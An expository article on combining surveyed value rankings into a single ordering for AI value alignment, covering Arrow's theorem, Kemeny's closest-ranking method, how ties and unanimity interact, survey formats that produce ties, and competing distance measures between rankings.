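# Combining surveyed value rankings into a single ordering, and the unanimity problem

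## Value rankings, ties and the task of combining them

Social choice theory is the study of how groups reach collective decisions by combining individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into one output (Christian List, *Social Choice Theory*). In a classic case, many people rank the same items from highest to lowest, and the task is to combine their rankings into a single ordering that represents them all. The items may be election candidates, building projects or, in some recent research on artificial intelligence, values such as safety, honesty and privacy.

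One well-known method picks the ordering with the smallest total distance from the orderings people gave. If people may rank items as tied, this method can declare two values equal even though some people rank the first higher and nobody ranks the second higher, which looks like a breach of unanimity. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, argued that the breach is acceptable if the orderings express judgments about what is better, but not if they express preferences. He returned to the argument in *Aggregation of value judgments differs from aggregation of preferences* (2016).

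### Why AI researchers want a single ordering

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, observe that this requires first establishing which values the system should follow, a question researchers often overlook. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the process of answering this question "value inference" and divide it into three steps. The first, identification, finds the values that matter in a given setting. In Abia Alonso and colleagues' example, security is relevant to traffic planning but tradition is not. Estimation then establishes how each person orders those values, and aggregation combines the individual orderings into one for the whole society.

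A personal assistant can skip the last step and follow its user's own ordering. But a shared system has the same norms for everyone, so whoever writes them needs an ordering for the group. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of participatory budgeting, in which a city's residents vote on how to spend a fixed sum of public money. Few residents take part. In Paris, about 137,600 people voted in 2023, some 6.5% of residents, and empirical studies have found that low participation skews the results towards wealthier citizens. An ordering of values that covers the whole population could help correct this.

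Liscio and colleagues themselves warn that people may cluster around several different orderings, so that one consensus "might not be representative of any individual". Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, respond by sorting people into groups and finding a separate agreement for each, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimates separate value systems for different groups. Splitting the population makes the disagreements smaller, but the members of a group still differ, and somebody still has to combine their answers.

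### Rankings, ties and profiles

A ranking orders items from highest to lowest and allows ties. Formally, it is a relation, "at least as high as", that meets two conditions. For any two items, at least one must rank at least as high as the other. The relation must also be transitive, meaning that if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. Mathematicians call such a relation a weak order. Two items tie when each ranks at least as high as the other, and a ranking without ties is called strict. Three items can be ranked in thirteen ways, six of which are strict.

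Suppose that three people rank safety, honesty and privacy:

- Ana puts safety first, honesty second and privacy third.
- Ben ties safety and honesty, and puts privacy below both.
- Chloe puts privacy first, and ties safety and honesty below it.

Social choice theorists call such a collection of rankings, one from each respondent, a profile. Only Ana's ranking is strict. One respondent ranks safety above honesty, and the other two rank them equally.

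A tie doesn't show why a respondent ranked two items equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) follows the usual convention in social choice and treats a tie as indifference. But a respondent might also tie two values because they have no way to compare them, which the same encyclopedia's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes from the values being equal.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

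The obvious way to combine a profile is to take the items two at a time and side with the majority. In 1785 the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet showed how this can go wrong. Divide a group into thirds, with these strict rankings:

| | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | safety | honesty | privacy |
| Second third | honesty | privacy | safety |
| Final third | privacy | safety | honesty |

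Two thirds of the group rank safety above honesty, two thirds rank honesty above privacy, and two thirds rank privacy above safety. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority rankings form a cycle, so no value ranks first. Rabinowicz traces the problem to the overlap between majorities. Only one third of the group ranks both safety above honesty and honesty above privacy, and one third is too few to form a majority for safety over privacy.

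He notes that the overlap can vanish entirely when a fourth item is added. If fairness is inserted immediately above safety in all three rankings, majorities favour safety over honesty, honesty over privacy, and privacy over fairness. Chaining these majority preferences together puts safety above fairness, even though every member of the group ranks fairness above safety.

How often cycles arise depends on how people's rankings vary. List reports that if every possible combination of people's rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the numbers of people and items grew. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

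The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes far beyond majority voting. Arrow asked what one might reasonably require of any method for combining rankings. In the modern statement of the theorem there are five conditions:

- The method must work for every possible profile.
- The result must always be a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks a above b, the result must rank a above b. This condition is called Weak Pareto, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.
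- The result for a and b must depend only on how respondents rank a against b. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict rankings the result follows whatever everybody else answers.

Arrow proved that, for two or more people and three or more items, no method meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second. Arrow had preferences in mind, but List points out that the theorem applies equally to other kinds of ordering, including "conflicting value rankings to be reconciled". So a researcher who surveys people's values has to either drop at least one condition or collect something richer than rankings.

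### Looking for the closest ranking

Arrow had begun with a list of conditions and looked for a method that satisfied them. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny began instead with a goal, which was that the result should resemble the respondents' rankings as much as possible. His method requires a measure of the distance between any two rankings. For each possible result, one adds up its distances to all the respondents' rankings, and the result with the smallest total wins. According to Rabinowicz, this goal is appealing because a result that stays as close as possible to the respondents' rankings gives the respondents as much influence as possible.

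Kemeny knew that his method has two drawbacks. Sometimes several rankings are equally close to the respondents' rankings, and the method returns all of them. More seriously, it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If respondents move privacy up or down but keep safety and honesty in the same order, the combined order of safety and honesty can still change. Kemeny did not give this objection much weight, because he thought that if the search for the most similar ranking conflicts with independence, the fault lies with independence. Rabinowicz accepts this kind of defence. In his view, if the goal is right and explains why a condition fails, that explanation may justify giving up the condition.

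Independence is fairly easy to give up, and almost every familiar voting method that asks people to rank three or more options violates it. Unanimity is a harder test. In an example with two values and ten people, three people rank safety above honesty, seven tie them, and nobody ranks honesty higher. A tie differs from three answers, while safety above honesty differs from seven. Each of these differences counts as the same distance, so the tie has the smaller total. Honesty above safety matches nobody's answer. The closest ranking is therefore a tie. If six of the ten people had ranked safety higher, safety would come first in the closest ranking.

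The result here violates Strong Pareto, which requires that if everyone ranks a at least as high as b, and someone ranks a higher, the result must rank a higher. Rabinowicz calls this the Pareto condition. The result doesn't violate Weak Pareto, which applies only when all ten people rank safety above honesty, or Pareto indifference, which requires a tie only when everyone ties the two items. The argument for Strong Pareto is that ranking safety higher would please three people and go against nobody, but the other seven may have meant exactly what they wrote, that the two values are equal.

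### Preferring and judging better

According to Rabinowicz, which of these considerations weighs more depends on what the rankings express. He contrasts two simplified models of voting. In a popular election or a referendum, voters contribute their preferences, and the outcome is something like a collective preference. In a committee of experts, members contribute opinions on a common question, and the outcome is the committee's opinion. The question can be factual, such as whether a planned bridge will withstand heavy traffic, or it can ask how the alternatives rank from best to worst. When it asks for a ranking, each member submits one that has the same form as a voter's.

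People often both prefer a to b and judge a better than b, and they often base the preference on the judgment. But someone can prefer a to b without a clear view of their relative value, or even while judging b better. In the second case, a may be better for that person though worse overall, or the preference may simply be irrational. For example, a resident might judge that a new clinic would be the best use of the city's money and still prefer a swimming pool at the end of their street.

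One could try to close this gap by translating preferences into judgments, as Christian List and Philip Pettit did in 2004. They treated a person's preference for a over b as the claim that, from that person's perspective, a is at least as good as b. Rabinowicz objects that if "from my perspective" only means "according to me", the translation removes the difference between preferences and judgments that it was supposed to handle. For instance, the resident who hopes for the pool does not believe that the pool is at least as good as the clinic.

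Real votes don't always fit either model neatly, as Rabinowicz grants. Committee members sometimes vote for what suits them, and some voters treat a referendum as a request for their opinion on what is best for society. On an intermediate reading of elections, each voter answers the question "Is this proposal good for you?" The answers are judgments, but each concerns a different voter's good.

### Two kinds of value ranking

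The term "value ranking" has two meanings. Rabinowicz uses it for an ordering of options, such as policies or careers, by how good they are. One option might be best, for example, and two others second-best. Surveys about AI more often produce an ordering by importance of the abstract values people use to assess such options, with safety above honesty, say.

An example from Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues includes both a ranking of values and a ranking of options. Four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, considering the values of power, tradition and safety. One friend gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each, which ranks safety first and ties power and tradition below it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same friend rates the private car 6 for power, 3 for tradition and 3 for safety, and rates car sharing 2, 5 and 5. The weighted sum is 3.6 for the private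 car and 4.4 for car sharing, so car sharing ranks higher for this friend.

People who rank values the same way can still rank options differently. Abia Alonso and colleagues mention that some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. Two such people could both put security first and rank firearms laws in opposite orders. AI researchers work with rankings of values and rankings of options. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value system as an ordering of the things being evaluated, whereas *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) describes models that weight or rank the values.

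Rabinowicz made his argument about options. It applies to rankings of values only if the survey elicits judgments, so that a respondent who puts safety above honesty is asserting that safety is more important, and one who ties them is asserting that they are equally important. The field's terminology is a poor guide to whether surveys do this. Liscio and colleagues describe ordering values by their importance as guiding principles, which sounds like judgment, but in the same passage they call the results "preference rankings".

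In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners which of twelve values they thought most important for AI systems. They also asked which of two conflicting values a system's developers should prioritise. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) includes a similar question about how important it is that a system respects people's privacy. These questions all ask for a judgment, though a respondent may still answer with a wish. One person may tie privacy and performance because they believe a medical system needs both equally, and another because they don't mind which one a film-recommendation service puts first.

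## Collecting the rankings and recording what a tie means

Surveys produce value rankings in three main ways: respondents order the values themselves, rate each value on a scale, or make choices from which researchers infer an order. Some of these formats rule out ties, while others produce many, often for reasons unrelated to any belief that two values are equal.

### Putting the values in order

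The best-known ranking instrument is the Value Survey, which the American psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1967. It has two lists of eighteen values, one of goals in life, such as freedom, and one of ways of behaving, such as honesty. Respondents rank each list in order of importance, and no two values may share a place. Survey researchers call this forced ranking. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) report in *Satisficing* that its defenders argue that values by their nature involve hard choices between attractive things. The defenders say that if people may rate each value separately, most will avoid these choices by calling everything important.

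Timbrook and Moroney (2016) point out in *Ranking* that someone who holds two values equal must still put one above the other in a forced ranking, and that the order is then arbitrary. They asked 48 students at the University of Dayton to sort ten possible reasons for choosing the university, such as cost and academic reputation, into a row of ten bins running from most to least important. Students could put several reasons in one bin, and 82% did. The sample was small, and reasons for choosing a university aren't moral values, but the result suggests that forced rankings hide many ties.

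When a forced ranking makes people order values they hold equal, their arbitrary choices may not cancel out. Krosnick and Alwin cite evidence that when a question offers no "don't know" option, some people pick the first or last answer because of its position. If many respondents think safety and honesty equally important and the printed list puts honesty first, a forced ranking could show a majority ranking honesty higher when no such majority exists. Forced ranking also cannot reveal a group in which some people rank safety higher and the rest hold the two values equal, which is the case that raises the problem of unanimity.

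*The Measurement of Values for Children* describes a shorter procedure that the sociologist Melvin Kohn used. Parents looked at thirteen qualities a child might have, such as good manners and self-control. They chose the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. This sorts the qualities into five levels of one, two, seven, two and one. Each parent's answers leave 23 of the 78 pairs of qualities tied. Twenty-one of those ties are among the seven middle qualities, which the parents never compared with one another.

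### Rating each value

*The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking values takes three times as long as rating them. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Value Survey, respondents rate each value separately, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. A researcher can then order the values by score, and two values with the same score tie.

Ties of this kind are common. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a representative survey of American adults, 468 people rated Kohn's thirteen qualities on a five-point scale. Krosnick and Alwin found that 9.8% of them gave all thirteen the same rating, and that about 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. Some of these ties are unavoidable, because anyone rating thirteen qualities on five levels must leave at least 11 of the 78 pairs tied.

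A longer scale doesn't solve the problem. In *Improving Value Ratings*, Beatty, Martin and colleagues asked 788 students and 421 of their parents to rate nine values on a nine-point scale, which had enough points for each value to get its own score. To test a remedy, they had some respondents rank the values and then do something unrelated before rating them, while others only rated them. The table shows the percentage who gave five or more values the same score.

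| | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8 | 18.2 | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| France | 17.9 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| Denmark | 30.4 | 12.0 | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| Germany | 45.8 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

Among students, ranking the values first cut the percentage sharply in every country, though the French difference was not statistically significant. Among parents, it made no significant difference in any country. A short exercise removed so many of the students' ties that it is hard to see them as settled judgments of equality. The exercise may also have led some students to report differences they didn't hold.

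According to the studies reviewed in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, ratings and rankings give much the same average order for a whole sample but agree much less about individuals, mainly because ratings allow ties. The search for the closest ranking uses each individual's answers, so the choice between ratings and rankings can affect its result.

Schwartz's questionnaires reduce the number of exact ties by measuring each broad value, such as security, with several items and averaging the scores. But a respondent who averages 4.5 on security and 4.3 on tradition is then recorded as ranking security higher, even though one slightly different answer might have reversed the order. A researcher could treat any gap of less than 0.3 as a tie, but the result may not be a ranking, because ties in a ranking must be transitive. Scores of 4.5 and 4.3 would tie, and so would 4.3 and 4.1, while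 4.5 would still rank above 4.1.

The European Values Study and its partner, the World Values Survey, also rely heavily on ratings, and researchers sometimes use these ratings to order values that no question asked people to compare. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly 34 European countries preferred religiosity to permissiveness by the share of people in each country who called religion important in their lives. This gave 0.94 for Georgia and 0.32 for the Netherlands, where 0.5 means indifference. But a country would also score 0.5 if half its people called religion important and half did not, even if nobody was indifferent between the two values. The measure also counts someone who is both devout and permissive as preferring religiosity.

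### Inferring values from choices in a Dutch survey

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents about energy policy, and 1,376 people took part. Each divided 100 points among six policies and could then give written reasons for supporting them. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, by Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, shows how to estimate each resident's value ranking from these answers. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, by Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), develops the method further.

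Four annotators identified eighteen values in the residents' written reasons, and the researchers kept the five most frequent. The residents never saw a list of values. The researchers made a matrix of values and policies, with a 1 where at least twenty of the written reasons for a policy mentioned the value and a 0 elsewhere. A value's importance score for a resident is the sum of the points the resident gave to the policies marked 1 for that value. The table shows the matrix and the scores for a resident who gave the policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points.

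| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation in a few places | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's points | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
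| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. To break the tie, the researchers check the resident's written reasons. If they mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation moves ahead. If they mention both values or neither, the tie stays. The rule relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate, so their values should appear in the reasons they give. The rule can't break ties for the 500 residents who wrote no reasons. It may also break a tie that was correct, since a person can mention cooperation and still think leadership is equally important.

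The two values tied because their rows in the matrix differ only under the policy of becoming a major energy supplier, and this resident gave that policy no points. Cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, so no division of points could put leadership above it. On choices alone, every resident who gives points to the supplier policy ranks cooperation higher, and all the others tie the two. A researcher who looked only at the resulting rankings would see that every resident ranks cooperation at least as high as leadership, though no resident ever compared the two values. Liscio and colleagues note a similar effect for cost-effectiveness, which comes first or ties for first for every resident because its row contains only ones.

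Small decisions about the matrix can also change which values tie. The annotators found cooperation in 17 of the reasons for large-scale generation, three short of the threshold for a 1 in the matrix. The earlier matrix of Siebert and colleagues has a 1 in that cell. Using it would raise this resident's score for cooperation from 80 to 100 and tie it with cost-effectiveness instead.

The researchers therefore also use each resident's reasons to correct the matrix. If a resident justifies a policy with a low-scoring value and never mentions the values that scored higher, the researchers change the 1s of those higher values to 0 for that policy. Suppose the resident in the table wrote only one reason, in support of the policy that residents do it themselves, and mentioned only self-determination. The other four values would each lose 40 points, making the scores 60, 50, 40, 40 and 70, and self-determination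 would move from last place to first. A further correction applies to residents whose reasons for different policies conflict.

To test the estimates, two evaluators read residents' points and reasons and judged which of two values ranked higher for that person. They could also answer that the values were equal, or "I do not know". Where the evaluators agreed with each other, the method that combined choices with reasons matched their judgment about 2.6 times as often as choices alone did. However, they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. The researchers discarded the "I do not know" answers, which made up 281 of the 1,047 judgments. The evaluators could separate ignorance from equality, but the estimation method produces a tie in both cases. When the researchers rank by reasons alone, residents who wrote few reasons end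 up with mostly tied values.

### Four reasons for a tie

The simplest reason is that the respondent judges the two values equally important, and a researcher should record this as a tie.

A tie may also mean that the respondent has no opinion, or has not made the effort to form one. Krosnick and Alwin call this lack of effort satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. They found that less educated respondents varied their ratings less, as one would expect if some ties come from the difficulty of the task. When they removed the respondents who had tied the most qualities, the correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity strengthened from −0.12 to −0.47, closer to what studies using rankings had found.

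In one case, respondents said whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were working for peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related when everyone had to reply, but the relation disappeared when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion and left out those who didn't. Someone with no opinion on how safety and honesty compare should therefore count as missing for that pair. Deciding afterwards who had no opinion is riskier, because discarding everyone who ties many values would disproportionately remove less educated people.

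A third possibility is that the respondent has thought hard and still can't rank the two. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this being on a par. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. We may not want to call either the greater artist, but we needn't think them equal. Chang's test is to imagine a slightly better Mozart. If the two artists were equal, this Mozart would be greater than Michelangelo, so if he isn't, the original two aren't equal.

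Rabinowicz explains the difference in terms of which preferences are rational. Two things are equally good if a rational person has to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one to the other. His account also allows for gaps, where someone neither prefers one thing nor is indifferent, so he can distinguish parity from outright incomparability.

Recording parity as a tie leads to a contradiction. Mozart would tie with Michelangelo, and Michelangelo would tie with the improved Mozart. Since ties in a ranking are transitive, Mozart would then tie with the improved Mozart, who is better by definition. So a researcher needs a separate code for "cannot compare" and has to accept that the respondent's answers don't form a complete ranking. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that people may find values incomparable, but estimate complete rankings as a first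 step because incomplete ones are hard to combine fairly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* codes each comparison of two options as 1 or 0 for a strict preference either way and 0.5 for indifference. It has no code for options that a person can't compare.

Finally, the instrument may be too coarse to record a difference that the respondent sees. This is why the seven middle qualities in Kohn's procedure tie, as do leadership and cooperation in the Dutch example. The researcher should mark such pairs as unresolved or, better, ask about them directly. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tests a format in which people compare values two at a time. When there are many values, the format deliberately omits some comparisons, which are also missing answers rather than ties.

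Coding all four alike can change the final ordering. In the earlier example, three of ten people rank safety above honesty and seven tie them, so the closest ranking is a tie. Suppose follow-up questions show that only two of the seven think the values are equally important and the other five have no opinion. Without those five, three answers favour safety and two favour equality, so safety ranks higher. Treating real ties as missing answers is just as serious a mistake. If all seven mean that the values are equal, excluding them leaves the order for all ten people to be decided by three.

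### What the questions ask

Whether the answers count as judgments depends on the wording of the question. Rokeach told respondents to order the values by their importance "to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life", and Schwartz's respondents score each value "as a guiding principle in my life". The European Values Study includes the question "How important is religion in your life?" These questions are all about the respondent's own life, so someone can truthfully put ambition above equality and still believe that equality should matter more for society. Two people who give opposite answers aren't disagreeing, because each is describing their own life.

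Other surveys come closer to asking everyone the same question. The sociologist Gerhard Lenski asked which of five things was "the most important for a child to learn to prepare him for life". Kohn's original question asked parents about a child of the same age and sex as their own, so they were answering about different children. The General Social Survey dropped the reference to a particular age and sex, so parents judged what is desirable in children generally. The World Values Survey asks everybody about the same thing, "what the aims of this country should be for the next ten years", in a question that comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work on changing values. Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, tested Inglehart's questions as rankings and as ratings on different parts of a sample, so researchers can ask for a judgment about society in either format.

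Some data mix the two kinds of question. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the question about religion in people's own lives with a moral question, whether divorce can be justified. The Dutch municipality asked, "What do you find important for future decisions on energy policy?" Residents answered by dividing points among policies and could favour those that would suit them best, even though the question sounds like a request for a judgment.

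The names of the values need similar care. Abia Alonso and colleagues used the example of security and guns to show that people can understand a value in opposite ways. They suggest splitting "security" into "personal security" and "public security". Otherwise, a respondent who cares a lot about one and little about the other might compromise by ranking "security" equal to privacy.

Timbrook and Moroney defined a tie by telling students to put two reasons in the same bin if they "were equally important". A survey of value judgments could do the same and add the answers their format lacked. The question might be "Which should matter more for society, honesty or privacy?", with five possible replies: honesty, privacy, both equally, I can't compare them, and I have no opinion.

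## Choosing a measure of distance between rankings

Kemeny's method can pick different winners from the same survey, depending on how one measures the distance between rankings. Most researchers use Kemeny's own measure, which he set out in full with J. L. Snell in 1962. Other measures compare positions, count the steps needed to turn one ranking into another, or give ties a different weight.

### Counting pairs

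The Kemeny–Snell distance treats a ranking as a set of ordered pairs. The pair (safety, honesty) belongs to the set if the ranking places safety at least as high as honesty. A strict order of two values therefore contributes one pair, and a tie contributes two. With S, H and P for safety, honesty and privacy, the three respondents from the earlier example have these sets:

| | Ranking | Ordered pairs |
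|---|---|---|
| Ana | S, then H, then P | (S,H), (S,P), (H,P) |
| Ben | S and H tied, then P | (S,H), (H,S), (S,P), (H,P) |
| Chloe | P, then S and H tied | (S,H), (H,S), (P,S), (P,H) |

The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that appear in one ranking's set but not the other's. Ana and Ben differ only over (H,S), so their distance is 1. Ben and Chloe are 4 apart, and Ana and Chloe are 5 apart. Comparing the values two at a time gives the same distances if agreement counts as 0, a tie against a strict order as 1, and opposite orders as 2. With three values, the largest possible distance is 6, between a strict ranking and its reverse.

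Duchin and Tapp (2026), in *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting*, describe the same measure as the length of a route between rankings. Each move merges two neighbouring levels of a ranking or splits one level in two, and in Kemeny–Snell units a move involving groups of r and s items has length r × s. The route from Ben's ranking to Chloe's first merges privacy with the two values above it, then splits privacy off at the top, and each move has length 2.

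Duchin and Tapp use half the Kemeny–Snell distance. If one breaks all the ties in two rankings using the same random order, this half-distance is the expected number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Halving every distance doesn't change which ranking is closest, but researchers who compare figures from different programs need to know which version each one uses.

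### The axioms

Kemeny and Snell proved that their measure is the only one that meets five conditions:

- **Metric conditions.** A distance is never negative, is zero only between identical rankings, and is the same in both directions. A detour through a third ranking is never shorter than the direct route, a rule called the triangle inequality.
- **Neutrality.** Renaming the items doesn't change any distance.
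- **Reduction.** If two rankings agree about the items at the top or bottom, removing those items leaves the distance unchanged.
- **Minimum.** The smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.
- **Betweenness.** If ranking y lies between x and z, the distances from x to y and from y to z add up to the distance from x to z.

They define y as lying between x and z if it contains every ordered pair that x and z share and no ordered pair that both lack. Ben's ranking lies between Ana's and Chloe's, and the distances add up as expected (1 + 4 = 5).

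Betweenness is the most important of the conditions. In *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, Can and Storcken (2013) give an example of a measure that lacks it, in which the distance between any two different rankings is 1. This crude measure meets the other conditions, but under it the closest ranking would be the one given by the most respondents.

Their proof also shows how betweenness determines how much each kind of disagreement adds to the distance. The order safety, honesty, privacy can be reversed in two ways using three swaps of neighbours. One way is to swap the top two values, then the bottom two, then the top two again. The other is to swap the bottom two, then the top two, then the bottom two again. Every ranking along both routes lies between the two ends, so the routes must be equally long, which is possible only if a swap at the top adds the same distance as a swap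 at the bottom.

A tie between safety and honesty lies between the two strict orders, and by neutrality it is equally far from both. The distance between a tie and a strict order must therefore be half the distance between the two strict orders.

Can and Storcken found that Kemeny and Snell did not need the reduction condition, because it follows from the other four. None of those four follows from the rest. For example, a measure that counts every disagreement about safety twice fails only neutrality. The minimum condition only sets the unit, so anyone who accepts the metric conditions but wants a different measure has to give up neutrality or betweenness.

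### Positions and steps

In 1978 Cook and Seiford, working in operations research, dropped Kemeny and Snell's version of betweenness. Their measure numbers the positions in a ranking from the top, and tied items share the average of the positions they occupy. Ben ties safety and honesty for first, so each gets 1.5. The distance between two rankings is the sum of the absolute differences in each item's position. Between Ana's and Chloe's rankings, safety differs by 1.5, honesty by 0.5 and privacy by 2, so the distance is 4.

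Rabinowicz points out that Cook and Seiford's axioms closely resemble Kemeny and Snell's and also single out one measure. The difference is that Cook and Seiford count a ranking y as between rankings x and z if each item's position in y falls within the range set by its positions in x and z.

Averaging the tied positions matters because the alternative some voting researchers use, giving tied items the worst position in their group, can badly understate disagreement, as Duchin and Tapp show. For example, one respondent might put fairness in a top group with ten other values and transparency in a bottom group with one other, while a second respondent swaps the two. The distance between their rankings is 13 with averaged positions but only 4 with worst positions, and it would stay at 4 if the top group had a hundred other values. Kemeny and Snell's count gives 24. With averaging, the Kemeny–Snell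 distance is always between one and two times Cook and Seiford's. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proves bounds of this kind for several measures, though which ranking is closest can still depend on the measure used.

Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, define the distance between two rankings as the number of steps needed to turn one into the other. In one step, an item tied with a group can move just above or below it, or an item directly above or below a group can join it. All other comparisons stay the same. Moving from "safety first, honesty and privacy tied second" to a tie between all three takes one step, whereas the distance is 2 under both of the other measures.

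### Condorcet's three rankings

Condorcet's cycle shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The three groups rank the values S–H–P, H–P–S and P–S–H, and a natural compromise is to tie all three values. The last two columns of the table give average distances to the three groups' rankings.

| | Ana to Ben | Ben to Chloe | Ana to Chloe | Condorcet: all tied | Condorcet: any one group's ranking |
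|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny–Snell | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8/3 |
| Cook–Seiford | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Duddy–Piggins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 8/3 |

The compromise of tying all three values loses under Kemeny–Snell and wins under the other two measures. On each pair of values, two groups agree and one dissents. Under Kemeny–Snell, siding with the majority on a pair adds 2 to the total distance from the groups' rankings, a tie adds 3, and siding with the dissenter adds 4. Tying every pair therefore gives a total of 9, or an average of 3 per group. Each group's own ranking sides with the majority on two pairs and with the dissenter on the third, for a total of 8. Siding with the majority on every pair would give a total of only 6, but the result would be the cycle.

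The two definitions of betweenness lead to the same contrast. The first two groups both rank honesty above privacy, but the all-tied ranking does not, so under Kemeny and Snell's definition it doesn't lie between their rankings, and going through it gives a distance of 6 instead of 4. Cook and Seiford's definition uses only positions. Safety moves from 1 to 3, honesty from 2 to 1 and privacy from 3 to 2. The all-tied ranking puts each of them at 2, which is within all three ranges, so it lies between the two groups' rankings, and the distance through it is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the direct distance.

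Rabinowicz worries that the Kemeny–Snell distance is too unfavourable to compromises, but Cook and Seiford's measure can be too favourable to them. If only the first two groups had answered, and were the same size, everyone would rank honesty above privacy. Yet on Cook and Seiford's measure, the all-tied ranking would be as close to the answers as either group's own ranking. The same is true of Duddy and Piggins's measure. The Kemeny–Snell distance rules out the all-tied ranking in this case, which is a good reason to use it when the rankings are judgments and agreement on a pair should matter. In the full cycle, it selects all three groups' rankings as equally close, and a researcher can report all three rather than a tie that nobody asserted.

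When no voter's ranking contains ties, a ranking with ties is never the unique closest under Kemeny–Snell, because some strict ranking is always at least as close. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*. Their proof corrects an example in Rabinowicz's 2011 paper, which says that the all-tied ranking is the unique closest when half the voters rank four options in one order and half in the reverse order. Each pair of options adds the same total distance whether the result ties it or orders it either way, so all 75 possible rankings are equally close.

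Changing the distance measure wouldn't fix the example. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any ranking to the two camps' rankings add up to at least the distance between those two rankings, so no ranking can have a smaller total distance than either camp's own.

### How much a tie should count

In 2006, Ronald Fagin and colleagues defined a family of distance measures with an adjustable penalty, p, for ties. As Duchin and Tapp describe it, each pair of items adds 1 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, and p if only one of them ties it. Setting p to ½ gives half the Kemeny–Snell distance. Any p from ½ to 1 gives a metric. Below ½ the triangle inequality fails, because going from one strict order to its opposite through a tie gives a total distance of 2p, which is less than the direct distance of 1.

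*Comparing top k lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) calls some measures of this sort "almost" metrics because they lie between fixed multiples of a true metric. So lowering the penalty p is not absurd, but within this family of measures it is the only way to make the compromise, the all-tied ranking, win in Condorcet's cycle. That ranking has an average distance of 3p, against 4/3 for each group's own ranking, so it wins only if p is below 4/9.

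The penalty matters most when opinion splits three ways. Suppose that four of ten people rank safety above honesty, three tie them and three rank honesty higher. The total distance is 3p + 3 if safety is put first and 7p if the two are tied, and the smaller total wins. At p = ½ the tie wins, with 3.5 against 4.5, and at p = 1 safety wins, with 6 against 7. The result switches at p = ¾. For any two values, p = ½ puts one first only if more than half of all respondents do, while at p = 1 the most common answer wins. In the earlier example with three people for safety, seven for a tie and nobody for honesty, the penalty doesn't change the result, because every disagreement is between ranking safety higher and tying the two.

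Romano and colleagues note that some well-known methods for "rank aggregation with ties" penalize a tie as much as a reversal, so a program may use p = 1 without this being obvious. *Beyond kemeny rank aggregation* (Akbari and Escobedo, 2023) develops a framework with an adjustable penalty, which lets a researcher see where the result changes.

Someone who wants near-even splits to come out as ties needs a different kind of method. In an example from Romano and colleagues, 51 of 100 judges prefer a to b and 49 prefer b to a. Kemeny–Snell ranks a higher because the total distance from the judges' rankings is then 98, compared with 100 for a tie. The "optimal bucket order" method instead looks for the ranking that best fits the proportions, 0.51 and 0.49, and ties the two.

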